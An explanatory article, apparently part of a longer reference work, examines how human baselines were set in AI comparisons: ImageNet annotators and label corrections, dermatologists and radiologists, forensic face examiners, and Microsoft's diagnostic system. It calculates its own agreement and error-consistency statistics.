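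Kaiming He and colleagues were fairly open about where the human figure came from. In a separate section, they explained that it came from one annotator, who had practiced on validation images, used a special interface with 13 examples per category, and labeled a random sample of 1,500 images. They also repeated the two main causes of his errors. Their program was good at the kind of distinction that most people find difficult. For instance, it correctly labeled a coucal and a komondor, which most people would recognize only as a bird and a dog.

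The program still made mistakes that a person would easily avoid, especially when an image required understanding context. It got every test image right in 113 categories, but it failed on 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. He and colleagues cautioned that on everyday categories, such as those in the older Pascal VOC contest, machines still made obvious errors in cases that were trivial for people. An average over 1,000 categories hides this pattern because it gives a rare dog breed the same weight as restaurants.

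Ioffe and Szegedy compared their program with humans in only one sentence of their results, where they wrote that it exceeded the "estimated accuracy of human raters" and cited the 2014 study. The abstract omits the word "estimated." The plural "raters" is also misleading, because the 2014 study had two raters and only one had an error rate near 5.1%. Karpathy's lab had made the same mistake on the public version of his labeling page, which credits the 5.1% to "our best annotators" and invites visitors to try to beat GoogLeNet.

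The wording changed at each step. The 2014 study concluded only that a trained person can outperform GoogLeNet. Saying that a program has surpassed human-level performance is a claim about what people cannot do, or at least do not usually do. Because the number stayed the same, a reader who saw only the later papers had little reason to notice.

### Points on a curve

Karpathy objected to this use of his score almost immediately, in a note added to his post on February 14, 2015. He wrote that he was astonished by the rapid progress, but that "human accuracy is not a point". He described it as a curve along which people trade effort and expertise for fewer errors. His own error rate of 5.1% was one point on the curve, and his labmates, who had almost no training and less patience, were at another, with error rates of up to 15%.

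Karpathy also considered which of his mistakes would be easiest to fix, and guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach an error rate of 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. The counts in the 2014 study make this plausible. His error rate would have been 3.2% without his 28 fine-grained errors, and 2.0% without the 18 errors from unawareness as well. These figures only subtract errors from one person's total, and real specialists would fix some of these errors and make others.

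AI Impacts, a research group, reported in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) that five untrained people had tried Karpathy's public labeling page. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. They were staff members and friends, not a random sample, and could spend as long as they liked on each image. Even so, their results suggest that the lab colleagues who had error rates of 13 to 15% were better at the task than most beginners would be.

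The date when programs reached "human level" on ImageNet depends on which of these people is the baseline. According to AI Impacts, programs passed its untrained median in 2012, when AlexNet won the contest with an error of 15.3%. GoogLeNet beat the second annotator in 2014, and the programs from Microsoft and Google narrowly beat Karpathy's score in 2015. Neither had reached the 3% error that he thought a team of dedicated experts could achieve.

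## From 2016: professionals as the comparison in medicine and face identification

Karpathy had to train himself for ImageNet because nobody sorts photographs into 1,000 categories for a living. Around 2016, researchers began to compare neural networks with professionals who already read medical images as part of their work. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) cited programs said to surpass medical professionals at detecting skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and irregular heartbeats.

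A professional's score is easier to interpret than a volunteer's. Readers know roughly what a radiologist is trained to do, and they care whether a program can do it as well. But professionals normally work with patient records, instruments, reference books and colleagues, and researchers often took some of these away for the test. Many studies also still used only a handful of doctors to represent a whole profession.

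### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

The best-known early comparison is *Dermatologist-level Classification of Skin Cancer with Deep Neural Networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), which *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, calls a landmark. It tested a neural network against at least 21 board-certified dermatologists on telling common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from harmless moles. For each image, the dermatologists decided whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The network did about as well as the dermatologists.

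The dermatologists had only the image, so they could not feel the lesion, ask how long it had been there or look at the rest of the patient's skin. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that dermatologists normally use such information.

The reference labels came from biopsies, in which a laboratory examines a sample of the tissue. This is a big improvement on ImageNet, where the labels came from other people looking at the same photograph, because a biopsy could settle a disagreement between dermatologists. But the test contained only lesions that somebody had thought worth a biopsy, so it reveals little about ordinary moles, which make up most of the marks on people's skin.

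Haenssle and colleagues later tested how much the missing information helped. They showed 58 dermatologists magnified images of skin lesions, first alone and then with clinical information and photographs of the patient. According to the review *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, the dermatologists' median sensitivity (the share of melanomas they caught) rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their median specificity (the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared) rose from 71.3% to 75.7%, which was statistically significant. For every 100 harmless lesions, a typical dermatologist would raise about 24 false alarms with the extra information, instead of 29 (this reference's own calculation). This narrowed the network's lead, but its specificity was significantly higher than the dermatologists' in both conditions.

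For chest X-rays, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked four radiologists at Stanford University to label 420 images. The radiologists had between 4 and 28 years of experience, and one specialized in chest imaging. They saw only the frontal view and had no information about the patient, such as whether there was a fever or a cough. The paper cites research suggesting that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses also need a side view. The program, CheXNet, worked under the same restrictions, which made the comparison even, but a hospital would not impose them on its radiologists.

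The researchers scored each radiologist four times, treating each of the other three radiologists and then CheXNet as correct, and averaged the results. They scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists in the same way. They had no biopsy results to settle disagreements about pneumonia, and they did not ask the radiologists to agree on an answer. The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that are right with the share of pneumonia cases the reader finds.

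| Reader | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 |
| Average of the four | 0.387 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |

CheXNet scored higher than the average of the four radiologists but lower than one of them, although the abstract describes its level as "exceeding practicing radiologists". The 95% interval for the difference from the average (0.005 to 0.084) just excludes zero, but Rajpurkar and colleagues computed it by resampling only the images, so it does not account for variation among radiologists.

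A higher score here also doesn't necessarily mean more correct diagnoses. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever of them counts as correct, so these numbers measure agreement. From the published averages, we calculate that the radiologists agreed with one another at an F1 of about 0.37, while CheXNet agreed with them at 0.435. A program could score higher than the radiologists by giving the most typical reading of each image, because that reading will usually be closer to each radiologist's answer than the other radiologists' answers are. This explanation is plausible because CheXNet learned from labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. CheXNet may also have been better at detecting pneumonia, but we can't tell that from agreement scores.

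In 2019, Liu, Faes and colleagues systematically reviewed 82 such studies in *A Comparison of Deep Learning Performance Against Health-Care Professionals in Detecting Diseases from Medical Imaging* (*The Lancet Digital Health*). Only 25 of the studies tested the model on external data, meaning images from a different source than the ones used to develop it. Only 14 tested the model and health professionals on the same external sample. In the other studies, the model might have benefited from images similar to those it was developed on, or the model and the professionals might have faced cases of different difficulty.

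In those 14 studies, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% for the models and 90.5% for the professionals. The best evidence available in 2019, which came from about one study in six, therefore supported a claim that the two were about equally accurate.

### Several human levels for faces

The early human scores on face matching came from crowd workers with no special skill. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave the same hard test to five groups of people and four algorithms. Participants rated how sure they were that each of 20 pairs of photographs showed the same person.

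Forensic facial examiners compare faces in detail for criminal cases and may have to defend their conclusions in court. Facial reviewers make quicker comparisons, for instance to generate leads. Super-recognizers are naturally exceptional at recognizing faces. Fingerprint examiners were a useful control because they have forensic training, but not in comparing faces. The last group was students.

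The score in the table is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant gives a higher rating to a random same-person pair than to a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Algorithm with the closest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 0.96 (2017) |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 0.85 (2017) |
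| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 0.85 (2017) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.76 (2016) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.68 (2015) |

Algorithms thus reached "human level" in 2015, 2016 or 2017, depending on the group they were compared with. If Phillips and colleagues had tested only students, the 2016 algorithm would have looked superhuman, even though it scored far below the typical examiner. Individual scores also varied widely around the group medians, so a job title is only a rough guide to how well a particular person will do.

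The order of the groups is not entirely settled either. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven super-recognizers scored 97% on another difficult matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. On a test based on passport officers' work, which involves checking one face against a list of candidates, the three groups scored 76%, 69% and 46%. The study describes super-recognizers and examiners as equally accurate because the differences between them were not statistically significant, but with only seven super-recognizers, it could easily have missed a real difference. The gap between super-recognizers and students was significant on both tests.

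Part of the difficulty is deciding who belongs in a group. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) found in *When two fields collide* that psychologists who study the range of human ability and researchers who work with police forces define super-recognizers differently and use different methods to identify them. Examiners are easier to define because a study can describe their job and training.

People with similar accuracy can also use a rating scale differently. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognizers' answers clustered at the confident ends. Examiners also agreed more with one another. Their graded answers might be more useful to a police force deciding how much to rely on a match, but a single accuracy figure would not show this.

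Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings of several examiners. The averaged ratings were substantially more accurate than individual ones, and they varied less because averaging helped the weaker examiners most. This is firmer evidence for the value of groups than the "optimistic" human in the 2014 ImageNet study, because a forensic laboratory could actually average its examiners' ratings.

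One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. The examiner and the algorithm judged each pair separately, and a formula merged their ratings, whereas Karpathy's colleagues had worked from GoogLeNet's suggestions. The result therefore shows that the two judgments complement each other, but not that an examiner who sees the algorithm's answer first will use it well.

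### Diagnosis with and without reference materials

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis shows directly what happens when professionals get some of their usual resources back. The first version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the answers and invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered.

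The reference label was the diagnosis in the published case. A second language model graded each answer on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the patient's treatment would be largely the same, and it counted as correct. Physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, mostly because the grading model had been too strict.

Microsoft recruited 21 doctors from the US and the UK, 17 of them primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and averaged 19.9% accuracy. The best doctor scored 41%. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached 85.5% in its most accurate configuration, and Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* described this as more than four times the accuracy of experienced physicians.

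The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues reasonably set this rule because the cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They wanted to measure the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", but they acknowledged that doctors can normally search, read textbooks, consult colleagues and refer a patient to a specialist.

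Time may also have mattered. The doctors had no time limit on each case, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many as possible during the study. They averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes each, or about seven hours in total (this reference's own calculation). The journal had selected these cases for being difficult and instructive.

The later version, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, included doctors who had textbooks and online references. The table shows its main results, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), beside those of the preprint.

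| Journal cases | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Doctors with references | not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | up to 85.5% | 83% |

The AI system's score was about the same in both versions, but its lead was much smaller in the *Science* version, mostly because the doctors scored higher. In the preprint it was 4.3 times as accurate as the doctors, and in the *Science* version it was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with references (this reference's own calculations).

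In the *Science* version, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them, which suggests that references raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. This is a better estimate of their effect than the rise from 19.9% to 36% between the two versions, which may differ in other ways, such as which doctors took part. It still assumes that the two conditions involved doctors of similar ability and cases of similar difficulty. The estimate would also be too high if any doctors with online access came across the published cases, which was the original reason for the ban.

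The unaided doctors' scores in the two tests, 19.9% and 22%, are close, which suggests that changes in the participants, cases or scoring did not make the later test much easier.

Even when the doctors could use references, the AI system led by 47 points, so withholding references cannot be the main explanation for its advantage over these doctors. We don't know how much of the gap would remain if the doctors could also consult colleagues, because Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians and not with teams of specialists, as EconoTimes notes. Nori and colleagues had themselves asked whether the right comparison is one physician or a hospital-like team.

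That question is especially relevant because MAI-DxO imitates a team. One language model plays five doctors, including one who keeps a list of likely diagnoses and another who argues against the leading one. The most accurate configuration in the preprint ran several of these panels and chose among their answers. As with the ImageNet programs of 2015, the researchers compared a machine committee with people working alone. Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model, however. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% as a single panel with no budget limit.

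The choice of cases also affected the size of the lead. On a set of more typical emergency department cases in the *Science* version, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, a ratio of 1.7. Neither set can show how often the system would diagnose a serious illness in someone who is well. Nori and colleagues noted that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had only a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

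## 2018 to 2026: ImageNet's people and labels measured again

While other researchers were comparing programs with doctors and forensic examiners, ImageNet's human baseline was still one person's error rate on 1,500 images. In November 2018, Shankar and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google began a more thorough measurement, which took over a year. They tested five people and revised the list of answers that counted as correct. By their figures, programs caught up with trained people in about 2020, five years after the first claims that they had. Other teams kept correcting the labels, and in 2026 one of them judged that roughly one in eight of the original labels had been wrong.

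### Five people and a 400-page guide

The five labelers, known as A to E, all co-wrote the study. Shankar and colleagues explained that they could hardly persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 categories and then label thousands of images. The baseline participants were therefore researchers who worked on the dataset, as in 2014, but there were more of them and they prepared for much longer.

Their training addressed three causes of human error identified in the 2014 study: confusing similar categories, not knowing that a category existed, and having too few examples. From mid-October to mid-December 2019, the labelers practiced on 3,000 validation images that were not in the test. They learned immediately whether each answer was right, and could ask for extra exercises on whatever they found difficult, such as terriers, monkeys, or marmots and beavers. They discussed their answers as a group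 and wrote a 400-page guide to telling categories apart, with entries for 431 of them. For the hardest dog breeds, they consulted a dog-competition judge with 20 years of experience.

The test had 2,000 images, and the labelers had 28 days to finish it. They could use the guide and 100 example photographs per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. Half of the images came from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The labelers spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, but some images took up to 40 minutes. The median time for the whole test was 36 hours.

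Each labeler gave one answer per image. Shankar and colleagues scored these answers by multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any label that reviewers had accepted for that image. To create these labels, A, B and C had spent three months reviewing the first guesses of 72 programs on 40,683 images. They marked 182,597 different guesses as right or wrong and found that 18.2% of the validation images had more than one correct label.

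| Multi-label accuracy (%) | Original images | New images | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeler B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeler C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeler D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeler E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50, a standard older network | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
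| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes, the best program tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

FixRes, which was trained on a billion Instagram photographs as well as ImageNet, did better than two of the five labelers and worse than three on the original images. Labeler E's lead over FixRes was statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.037), but the labelers' average accuracy, 95.2%, was slightly below FixRes's. The labelers' error rates ranged from 2.7% to 8.1%, even though they had the same training and guide. If we treat them as a random sample of people with this much preparation, the 95% interval for the average accuracy of such people runs from about 92.6% to 97.7% (this reference's own calculation). FixRes is well inside it, so we can't tell from this half of the test whether the best program of 2020 was better or worse than a typical trained person.

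The comparison with older programs is much clearer. By this measure, all five labelers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the programs of early 2015, when Microsoft and Google reported that their programs had passed the human level.

The gap was widest on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, where all five people beat FixRes on both halves of the test. The best human score was 99.1% on the original images and 99.8% on the new ones, compared with 95.0% and 89.1% for FixRes. People made most of their mistakes on animals. Every labeler got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 programs failed on 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images were missed by every person and every program.

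The labelers also seemed to know when an image was hard for them. On the roughly three-quarters of images that took them a median of a minute or less, their accuracy on the original set was between 97.6% and 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for FixRes.

People's scores were also more stable. Each labeler's accuracy on the new images was within a point of their accuracy on the original ones, while the programs lost between about 5 and 8 points. As a result, all five people beat the best program on the new images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites research that attributes the programs' lower scores on ImageNetV2 to an unintended bias in how its creators selected the images. But even if the selection made the images harder for programs, it did not make them noticeably harder for people with a guide and plenty of time. A developer who used only the original test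 to judge whether a program had reached human level would have overestimated how well it would do on very similar photographs.

### People who helped write the answers

The study's main weakness is that A, B and C had decided which labels counted as correct for images they later labeled in the test, so they might have remembered some of the answers. To reduce this risk, they did not look at the data for six months, and the team added D and E, who had never seen the test images. D and E averaged 96.5% on the original images, compared with 94.3% for A, B and C (averages calculated for this report), so having seen the images before does not appear to have helped much.

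It is harder to rule out the effect of the labelers' shared idea of what each category means. Some photographs could show either a lakeshore or a seashore, and a person who helped set the standard for such cases will tend to give answers that meet it. After the test, all five labelers also took part in a second review of the labels. They needed it because the accepted labels included only those that some program had guessed, so a person's correct answer could be missing. Nobody could look up their own test answers during the review, and each image came with guesses from both programs and people. These precautions are sensible, but the reviewers had trained and written the guide together, and they added labels to 531 images.

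### How the scoring rule changes the comparison

Shankar and colleagues argued that neither of ImageNet's usual scores measures meaningful accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is too strict when a photograph contains several objects from ImageNet's list of labels. An image with the reference label "desk" may also show a screen, a keyboard and a coffee mug, but a program that answers "screen" gets no credit. Another image is labeled "picket fence", although the fence is behind a group of people in wedding clothes and "gown", "suit" and "groom" are also on the list.

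Top-5 accuracy solves much of this problem but is too lenient on images with one object. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who can recognize a turtle can list all five and be right without knowing which kind it is. For the 72 programs, multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy.

Programs' results rose and fell together across the scores, so the choice of score made little difference to their ranking. The choice matters more when programs are compared with people, because a program can learn the dataset's labeling patterns. Beyer and colleagues found an example in the category "desktop computer". Most of these photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are separate categories. Someone who recognized every object and picked one correct label at random would match the reference label 29.9%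 of the time. Two of the best programs matched it 71.1% of the time. They had apparently learned from more than a million labeled images which of several correct names ImageNet tends to use.

A person with a few dozen examples per category has little chance of learning this. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) gave workers a short list of plausible labels for each image, including the reference label, and asked them to choose the main object. Their combined choice matched the reference label on only about 80% of images. The best programs that year had a top-1 accuracy of about 88%. A developer could have compared these figures and claimed that programs were far better than people at naming what is in a photograph, when much of the difference came from knowing which object happened to be labeled in ImageNet.

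### From 0.3% wrong labels to 12%

Multi-label accuracy depends on which labels reviewers accept, and several teams have revised ImageNet's labels since 2020. Beyer and colleagues collected label suggestions from a varied group of programs. They kept the original label without a new review when all the programs agreed with it, and sent the remaining 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images to crowd workers. Five workers judged each image and saw up to eight candidate labels at once. The team then dropped 3,163 images that were left with no label.

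They then scored ImageNet's original labels against the new ones, as they would a program's guesses. The original labels were right on 90.02% of the remaining images. Two programs scored 90.55% and 90.54%, so the workers slightly preferred the programs' answers to the official ones. One of the two, NoisyStudent, was not among the programs that had suggested labels, so it is less likely to have scored higher only because the candidate list favored it.

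Later progress on ImageNet also looks smaller when measured with the new labels. Among the weaker half of the programs, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Beyer and colleagues concluded that some of the recent gains came from fitting the quirks of the original labels.

By 2022, programs made so few mistakes that researchers could inspect each one by hand. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this for ViT-3B, a large Google program that made 676 apparent mistakes on the 20,000 validation images Shankar's team had relabeled. Five of the researchers reviewed the mistakes, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and voted. In one photograph, the program answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified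 the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of taxis there with the same model and license plates, so they accepted the answer.

Reviewers overturned 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, because the program was right, the case was unclear or the reference label was at fault. This raised the program's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of its remaining mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the categories. For example, it called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

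Vasudevan and colleagues also rescored labeler E, the most accurate person in the 2020 study, on the original 1,000 images from that test:

| Multi-label accuracy with the 2022 labels (%) | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler E | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Greedy Soups, another program | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |

Labeler E's score barely changed, from 97.3% to 97.4%, after a different panel revised the labels. This is some evidence that the labelers' shared standard had not inflated the human scores. The check was only partly independent, because one researcher, Rebecca Roelofs, worked on both studies and the new panel used the 2020 guide.

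Greedy Soups beat labeler E by about 12 images out of 1,000, and all of this lead came from images of organisms. On objects, labeler E was ahead by about one image (both figures are this reference's own calculations). The review may also have favored the programs a little. The panel examined every image that the two programs had apparently gotten wrong, and it accepted many of those answers as correct. It reviewed labeler E's mistakes only when they fell on these same images. In the 2020 study, the labelers had reviewed people's unfamiliar answers so that nobody would lose credit for a correct one. A fair comparison needs such a review for both people and programs every time the labels change.

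The same study also showed how arbitrary a single label can be. It found that 797 of the validation images also appear, pixel for pixel, among the training images, each with a different label there. Vasudevan and colleagues could check 331 of the training copies against the multi-label answers, and 219 had a label that was also acceptable. So in most of the cases they checked, ImageNet had given one photograph two correct labels and would have marked one of them wrong.

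The largest revision is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues released in August 2026 after seven trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 validation images. The annotators worked on groups of related categories and saw suggestions from programs beside each image. The labels were incorrect for 12% of the images. We calculate from the published totals that about 8.3% of all images show something from a different ImageNet category and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet category.

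In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that only 0.3% of the labels were wrong. Chance can't explain the difference, because the five errors they found in 1,500 test images give a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 0.8%, and a 12% error rate would have produced around 180 (this reference's own calculations). The two teams checked different sets of images, but this is unlikely to matter much, because ImageNet's organizers had divided new photographs between the validation and test sets at random.

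A better explanation is that the teams asked different questions. ImageNet's original workers had only accepted or rejected a single proposed label. Tsipras and colleagues repeated this procedure with several candidate labels per image, each judged separately. For nearly 40% of images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. A label can therefore seem right until someone sees the alternatives, as when a feather boa is labeled "quill" or a school bus "passenger car". If the organizers also started from the existing label in their 2014 check and asked whether it was plausible, they would have missed many of the same mistakes.

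The 2026 annotators also had more help with difficult species. They could compare a photograph with expert-verified pictures on iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations. Volkov and colleagues used a reverse image search to trace one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to a non-expert. Earlier reviews had suggested that errors were common in such categories. Shankar and colleagues cite a study in which bird experts estimated that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images were misclassified. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimated error rate of over 5.8% for the whole validation set. That estimate comes from a project in which software flagged suspicious labels and crowd workers checked them.

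Part of the 12% probably comes from changes to the rules. The annotators rewrote the definitions of some categories to fit the photographs in them. The "tiger cat" category, for example, contained striped house cats, wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. They also decided to label only what a viewer notices immediately, so an original label that names a tiny object in the background could now count as wrong.

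The exact figure may still change. None of the annotators were wildlife experts, the programs' suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checks was still under way, although Volkov and colleagues expected only minor corrections. Its rough size is more certain, because Beyer and colleagues found, using a different method, that the original labels failed on about 10% of the images they kept. The 0.3% is better read as the share of labels that looked clearly wrong to someone who started from the label.

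If about 12% of the labels in Karpathy's sample were also wrong, his score is harder to interpret. About 180 of his 1,500 images would have had wrong labels, but his five guesses missed the reference label on only 76. His guesses must then have included at least 100 of the wrong labels (this reference's own calculation). This is plausible, since a wrong label usually names something similar or something else in the picture, and a careful person lists it along with the correct one. The 2014 analysis would therefore have missed many label errors, because it looked for them among the answers that people and GoogLeNet got wrong under top-5 scoring. Karpathy's 5.1% error rate would also partly reflect how well he could predict ImageNet's labels, including the wrong ones.

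Human judgment alone may not be enough to correct the labels further. In an earlier case study, members of the same group looked at difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators. About half the time, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models together produce better labels than either does alone. Using such labels complicates any future human baseline on ImageNet, because people would be taking a test whose answers partly came from models like those they are being compared with.

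### What equal conditions would mean

Even with better labels, a comparison is unfair if people and programs are tested under different conditions, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A low score can mean that someone lacks an ability, or only that the test prevented them from showing it. He proposed testing people under some of a machine's limits, testing machines under some of a person's, and adapting tasks so that both have a fair chance.

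In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke and colleagues (2021) described an apparent difference between people and programs that largely disappeared when they changed the test. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs to the smallest piece that people could still recognize. Cropping a little more made people fail abruptly but affected programs much less. But those pieces had been chosen to be at the limit for people. When Funke and colleagues let a program find the smallest pieces that it could recognize, its performance also fell sharply with further cropping.

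The 2020 ImageNet test gave some advantages to people and others to programs. The labelers had a guide and could think for 40 minutes, while a program spends the same amount of computation on every image. But the programs had learned from over a million labeled photographs, and the people had practiced on 3,000. These conditions are reasonable for testing whether a program could replace a careful human labeler, since a real labeler could also look things up. They are less suitable for comparing vision, because the result depends so heavily on knowledge of dog breeds.

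Researchers who study vision usually remove that knowledge from the test. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used data from experiments in which people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose from 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. They did not have to tell two terriers apart or remember a long list. The programs saw the same images, and the researchers converted the programs' answers from 1,000 categories to the same 16. People and programs both scored about 96% on ordinary photographs, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them.

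### Failing on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa that discounts the overlap expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is the share they would reach by chance if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that their failures overlap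 as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means that their failures overlap less than chance predicts.

The clearest results came from 1,280 altered images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network that its designers had modeled on the primate visual system. CORnet-S was no closer to people than ResNet-50, and AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 contest, was slightly closer than either. Years of rising accuracy on ImageNet had not made the programs' mistakes on these images more like people's mistakes.

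Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the 16 programs they tested very probably used different strategies. The altered images were designed to reveal such differences, so the low figures do not show that people and programs disagree as much on normal photographs. On silhouettes, though, the more accurate programs made errors more like people's. High error consistency would not prove that two observers work in the same way, since different methods can fail on the same hard images.

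The counts published in 2014 are detailed enough to calculate error consistency for ImageNet's original baseline. (All the results in the rest of this section are this reference's own calculations.) Karpathy and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of 1,500 images and both wrong on 30. Karpathy's accuracy was 0.949 and GoogLeNet's was 0.932, which gives:

Observed agreement = (1,352 + 30) / 1,500 = 0.921

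Expected agreement = 0.949 × 0.932 + 0.051 × 0.068 = 0.888

κ = (0.921 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) = 0.30

The two human annotators had 204 images in common. They were both right on 174 and both wrong on five, and their accuracies on these images were 0.946 and 0.882:

Observed agreement = (174 + 5) / 204 = 0.877

Expected agreement = 0.946 × 0.882 + 0.054 × 0.118 = 0.841

κ = (0.877 − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841) = 0.23

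The data are far too thin to establish that Karpathy's failures were more like GoogLeNet's than like the other person's, although the results would mean that if taken literally. The approximate 95% interval is 0.20 to 0.39 for Karpathy and GoogLeNet, and 0.03 to 0.43 for the two people. The second interval is consistent with the two people's mistakes being almost unrelated, or considerably more alike than Karpathy's and GoogLeNet's.

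Removing the two shared failures that Russakovsky and colleagues blamed on wrong reference labels lowers κ for the two people from 0.23 to 0.14. A wrong label can make observers look similar because everyone who recognizes the object is marked wrong. If Karpathy and GoogLeNet both failed on all of the roughly five images with known label errors in their sample, removing those images would lower their κ from 0.30 to about 0.26.

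The 0.30 also cannot be compared with the 0.068 for people and ResNet-50, because Karpathy worked under different conditions, any of which could change κ. He had five guesses per image, 1,000 categories and as much time as he wanted, and he was looking at ordinary photographs.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that many published results of this kind, including some influential ones, are not statistically reliable. It recommends at least 1,000 images per observer and a test hard enough to keep accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%, because very accurate observers make too few mistakes to compare. Karpathy and GoogLeNet had enough images in common, but both were right more than 93% of the time. The two people had only a fifth of the recommended number of images in common.

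## 2024 to 2026: expert scores on tests of hazardous biology knowledge

ImageNet's reviewers could often settle a disputed label by looking more closely at the photograph or finding out where it came from. Questions about laboratory work are harder to settle, because deciding why an experiment failed and what to try next takes professional judgment. Specialists often disagree in these judgments, so an expert's score is hard to interpret. AI developers nevertheless use one such score to judge whether a model's knowledge of biology deserves attention.

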